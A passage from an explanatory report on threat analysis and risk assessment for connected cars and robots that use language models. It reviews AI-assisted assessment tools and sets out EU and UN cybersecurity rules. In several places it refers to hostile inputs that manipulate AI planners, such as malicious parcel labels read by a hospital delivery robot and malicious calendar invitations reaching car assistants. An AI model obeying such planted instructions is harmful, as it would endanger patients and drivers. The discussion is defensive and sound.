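Yang and colleagues say that the tool equalled or beat the experts on every quality in all six systems, but the average for repetition doesn't fit that claim. The bigger limitation is that the experts compared the trees but not the feasibility points, so the study doesn't show whether the tool rates attacks as a person would. The times also cover only drawing the tree, and someone still has to describe the system first and check the result afterwards.

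Outside cars, the tool reproduced two published attacks on a drone and added one on the communication between drones in a swarm, an idea that other researchers had already discussed. Nobody tried these attacks on a real drone. Companies including Xiaomi have used the tool to generate more than 8,200 attack trees, which shows that engineers find it useful but not that the trees are correct.

People still choose which threats to analyse, correct the trees and ratings, and run the tests. Choosing the threats may be the most important step for a new kind of machine. DefenseWeaver might have found many routes to the delivery robot's wheels, but someone would first have had to name the parcel label as a starting point.

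Software can also review a finished TARA. *LLM-Assisted TARA*, a thesis from Gothenburg, describes a tool that uses fixed rules to check whether a document is complete and whether its parts refer to each other correctly. A language model then explains the findings and comments on consistency. Over several rounds of refinement, the tool's agreement with expert assessments rose from 51.9% to 74.1%, and the accuracy of its verdicts from 70.4% to 88.9%. All four percentages would fit a set of 27 judgements, in which case the rise in agreement amounts to six more matches.

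Raw agreement can also flatter a tool, because two reviewers who approve most things will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each item either passes or fails, and both the tool and the expert pass 80% of them. They would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so an agreement of 74.1% gives a kappa of only 0.19, where 0 is pure chance and 1 is perfect. If both passed half of the items, the same 74.1% would give 0.48. The thesis's figures are therefore encouraging as a sign of progress but don't settle how much an engineer can rely on the tool.

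The thesis concludes that experts are still needed wherever a judgement depends on the project, its architecture or evidence outside the document. One example is the claim in the hospital's TARA that only pharmacy staff put parcels in the tray. A reviewing tool could confirm that the claim is present and linked to the right threat, but somebody would have to go to the pharmacy to check whether it is true.

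## Who must carry out such an assessment, and when?

The hospital's team chose to carry out its TARA. A carmaker that wants to sell in the European Union has to do something similar by law, and robot manufacturers will soon face comparable duties. But no one has a clear duty to assess the delivery robot, the hospital's server and the rented planning model together.

### What the law asks of carmakers

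UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, which a manufacturer needs before it can sell a vehicle model. In the EU, it has applied to new types of car, bus and lorry since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The United States isn't party to the agreement behind the regulation, so the regulation doesn't govern General Motors' rollout of Gemini there.

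The regulation binds the vehicle manufacturer, which needs a certificate for the company and an approval for each vehicle type. The certificate covers the company's processes for finding, treating and monitoring cyber risks, and lasts at most three years. To get an approval, the manufacturer must complete an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle's parts and how they interact with each other and with outside systems.

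*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) doesn't prescribe a method for the assessment. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. But the Vehicle Certification Agency says the regulation's requirements closely match the standard's, so the standard's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the obvious way to comply.

The authority checks documents on the risk assessment, tests, protections, suppliers, attack detection and logging. It then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. A threat that the manufacturer wrongly rated as low may therefore escape testing, as could have happened in the DefenseWeaver trials. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored risks on the regulation's own threat list, or if its protections or tests were inadequate.

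The regulation sets no maximum risk value. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) notes that there are no uniform criteria for judging a vehicle, because ISO/SAE 21434 lets each company weigh its own risks. Authorities must share their methods with each other, which should reduce differences, but two could still disagree about the same car.

The threat list includes forged messages, malicious updates, compromised servers and owners tricked into helping an attacker. It doesn't name language models or hidden instructions, and the closest entry is accepting information from an untrusted source. Manufacturers also have to consider any other relevant risk, so a carmaker can't leave out malicious calendar invitations on the grounds that they aren't listed.

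After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles on the road and deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. It must report to the authority at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects cybersecurity or the approval documents. Adding a language-model assistant by download could easily be such a change. The regulation doesn't specify whether the assistant's provider replacing the model in the cloud also counts as one.

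### The EU's assessment of connected vehicles

The NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU member states work with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined what these rules miss. For its *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), national experts identified 107 risks and rated the impact and likelihood of each. Fourteen received the highest rating given to any risk, critical impact with medium likelihood.

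| Part of the system | Top risk scenarios |
|---|---|
| Decision-making | Crafted inputs change how the car drives; a hostile state corrupts the driving software during training; an attacker reaches the software from another system |
| Vehicle control | An attacker disrupts the moving car through its radio connections; makes the batteries burn; manipulates the control units |
| Connectivity | An attacker uses it to reach other systems |
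| Sensors | An attacker uses them to reach other systems; reaches them from other systems |
| Charging | An attacker overcharges the battery, which may explode |
| Cloud | An attacker hides a backdoor in a widely used open-source library; sends out a malicious update |
| Suppliers | A hostile state forces a vehicle manufacturer to build in hidden means of manipulating its fleet; forces a major parts supplier to do so |

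The ratings don't rank these 14 against each other. The group knew of no recorded attack on a vehicle's onboard AI outside research, but its experts considered such an attack plausible.

The group concluded that the approval rules address 10 of the 14 scenarios, provided manufacturers apply them properly. The other four are the charging attack and the three that involve a hostile state. The rules don't handle the hostile-state scenarios well because a supplier may already have legitimate remote access to the vehicle, and manufacturers check the content of their own updates. In 2022 a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine, and in 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop its buses. These cases show that manufacturers can control vehicles remotely, but not that any state has forced one to do so. The group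 calls such an attack unlikely but potentially devastating.

The standard's feasibility points work poorly for a supplier who attacks, because they measure the effort of getting knowledge and access that a supplier already has. A TARA team should therefore consider the supplier as a separate attacker, and the hospital should do the same for the company that runs its planning model.

The group's 16 recommendations aren't binding. It mainly asks the Commission and member states to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for decision-making, connectivity and control systems that receive remote updates. It also recommends that member states have the power to exclude such suppliers from critical supply chains. The group asks manufacturers to consider the identified risks in their own risk management, secure their cloud systems and tell customers more about the data their cars produce.

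### What the law asks of robot manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most robots. It excludes vehicles that fall under the UN regulation, but the NIS Cooperation Group notes that it covers some car components sold separately. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) summarises the main duties. The manufacturer must assess the product's cyber risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and check its third-party components. During a declared support period, the manufacturer must also keep the risk assessment up to date, fix vulnerabilities and supply updates. The Act doesn't require a TARA as such. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, some products may also need an assessment by an outside body before sale.

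Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026 (Jones Day, 2026). TechInformed reports that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. A researcher's demonstration alone wouldn't trigger the duty to report a vulnerability, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it.

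The reporting duty also covers older products, even after support for them has ended. The rest of the Act generally applies to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A delivery robot that the hospital buys in 2026 may therefore never have to meet the Act's design requirements.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers physical safety, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of any interference with it. A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A fixed speed limiter and a restricted set of destinations would help the delivery robot meet these requirements.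 If the hospital later fitted an arm that the manufacturer hadn't planned for and that required new safeguards, the hospital could take on the manufacturer's duties.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as security affects safety. The standard doesn't cover hospital delivery robots.

The AI Act adds requirements for AI that serves as a safety component. For vehicles, these requirements work through the type-approval rules. The NIS Cooperation Group gave 2 August 2027 as the date for full implementation, but that date is no longer reliable because the EU amended the Act after the group published its assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI.

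| Law | Who mainly has to comply | Dates in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | 6 July 2022 for new types; 7 July 2024 for existing types |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products, including robots | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machines | 20 January 2027 |
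| AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

### When another company supplies the model

For cars, the manufacturer remains responsible. Only the manufacturer can obtain approval under the UN regulation, so it has to pass security requirements on to the model's provider by contract. The approval authority must refuse approval if the provider won't supply enough information to judge the vehicle.

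The regulation has less detail on companies that buy and operate vehicles. In an April 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN vehicle rules, the UK pointed out that the operator of an automated vehicle service is a customer, not a supplier. An attacker who broke into the operator's computers might be able to send commands to its vehicles, but the regulation doesn't define how manufacturers should manage that risk. In a May paper, Germany asked what happens to a manufacturer's post-sale duties if it goes out of business. Both papers were submissions to UN working groups and didn't change the regulation.

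For robots, who must carry out the assessment depends on who chose the model. The Cyber Resilience Act treats cloud software as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. A manufacturer that sold the delivery robot with a planning model already connected would at least have to consider that model in its risk assessment. But the hospital rents its model separately. The robot's manufacturer can therefore argue that its duties cover only the robot, and the model's provider may not know that the model is controlling a robot.

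The Cyber Resilience Act places these duties on manufacturers, so it doesn't require the hospital to assess the combination either. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires larger hospitals to manage their cyber risks but doesn't prescribe a TARA. The label attack falls into this gap because it depends on the robot's camera, the hospital's prompt and the provider's model. The hospital can partly close the gap with contracts that specify who tests malicious labels and who tells the others about an attack.

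### Does a certificate go out of date?

Even if one company is responsible for everything, its assessment may not stay valid. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Cyber Resilience Act depends on four assumptions: finding vulnerabilities takes skilled people a long time, a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it sells it, attacks are rare enough to notice, and fixes can keep pace with discoveries. AI hacking tools undermine all four. When discoveries outpace fixes, manufacturers can cope by fixing the most dangerous vulnerabilities first. But if the other three assumptions fail, he says, a product that passes every check can become easy to attack a week later, even though nobody has changed it.

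Mayoral-Vilches writes about attackers who improve while the product stays the same, whereas the hospital's model itself changes. He explicitly excludes the security of AI systems as products.

His main evidence is a dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with working exploits. The median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He acknowledges that the data cover only the roughly 1% of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and that most of the fall came before AI hacking agents were in use. The figures therefore support his claim that scheduled updates can be too slow, but they don't show that AI caused the change.

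The Act requires a formal conformity assessment only once, unless the manufacturer substantially modifies the product. But the manufacturer must keep updating the risk assessment and fixing vulnerabilities throughout the support period. If an AI tool finds a new flaw in a robot during that period, the manufacturer has to deal with it even if the robot hasn't changed. The argument that certification is too static is stronger once support ends, because the manufacturer still has to report attacks but no longer has to fix the flaws behind them. Robots often stay in use for years, so this could affect many of them.

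This argument is weaker for cars, because the UN regulation already requires manufacturers to check whether their protections still work against new threats. An authority can withdraw the certificate of a manufacturer that falls short. A yearly report is slow compared with an attack that appears within hours, but manufacturers must monitor continuously.

Mayoral-Vilches wants the EU to reopen assessments when attackers' abilities change significantly, and to replace the one-time check with continuous testing and defence by AI agents under human supervision. When he tested such a defence on two robots, the share of objectives the attacker achieved fell from 79% to 14% on a Unitree G1 and from 75% to 8% on a Hookii lawnmower.

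He works for Alias Robotics, which makes the defence product he tested, so these results need independent confirmation. The paper also attributes 38 flaws to the lawnmower, but the original study found nine in the lawnmower and 38 across three robots. More importantly, the robots are weak evidence that a properly certified product can still be hacked. The attacks used shared keys and an open debugging service, and a manufacturer could hardly claim that a robot sold with those published flaws had no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fixing them would be an ordinary duty under the Act and wouldn't require an AI defender.

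His proposal to reopen assessments when attackers improve doesn't depend on that product. The hospital already lists newly published attacks among the events that reopen its TARA, and it could add the release of a much more capable hacking model. It could also ask its suppliers to confirm every year that their protections still work, as carmakers already have to do.
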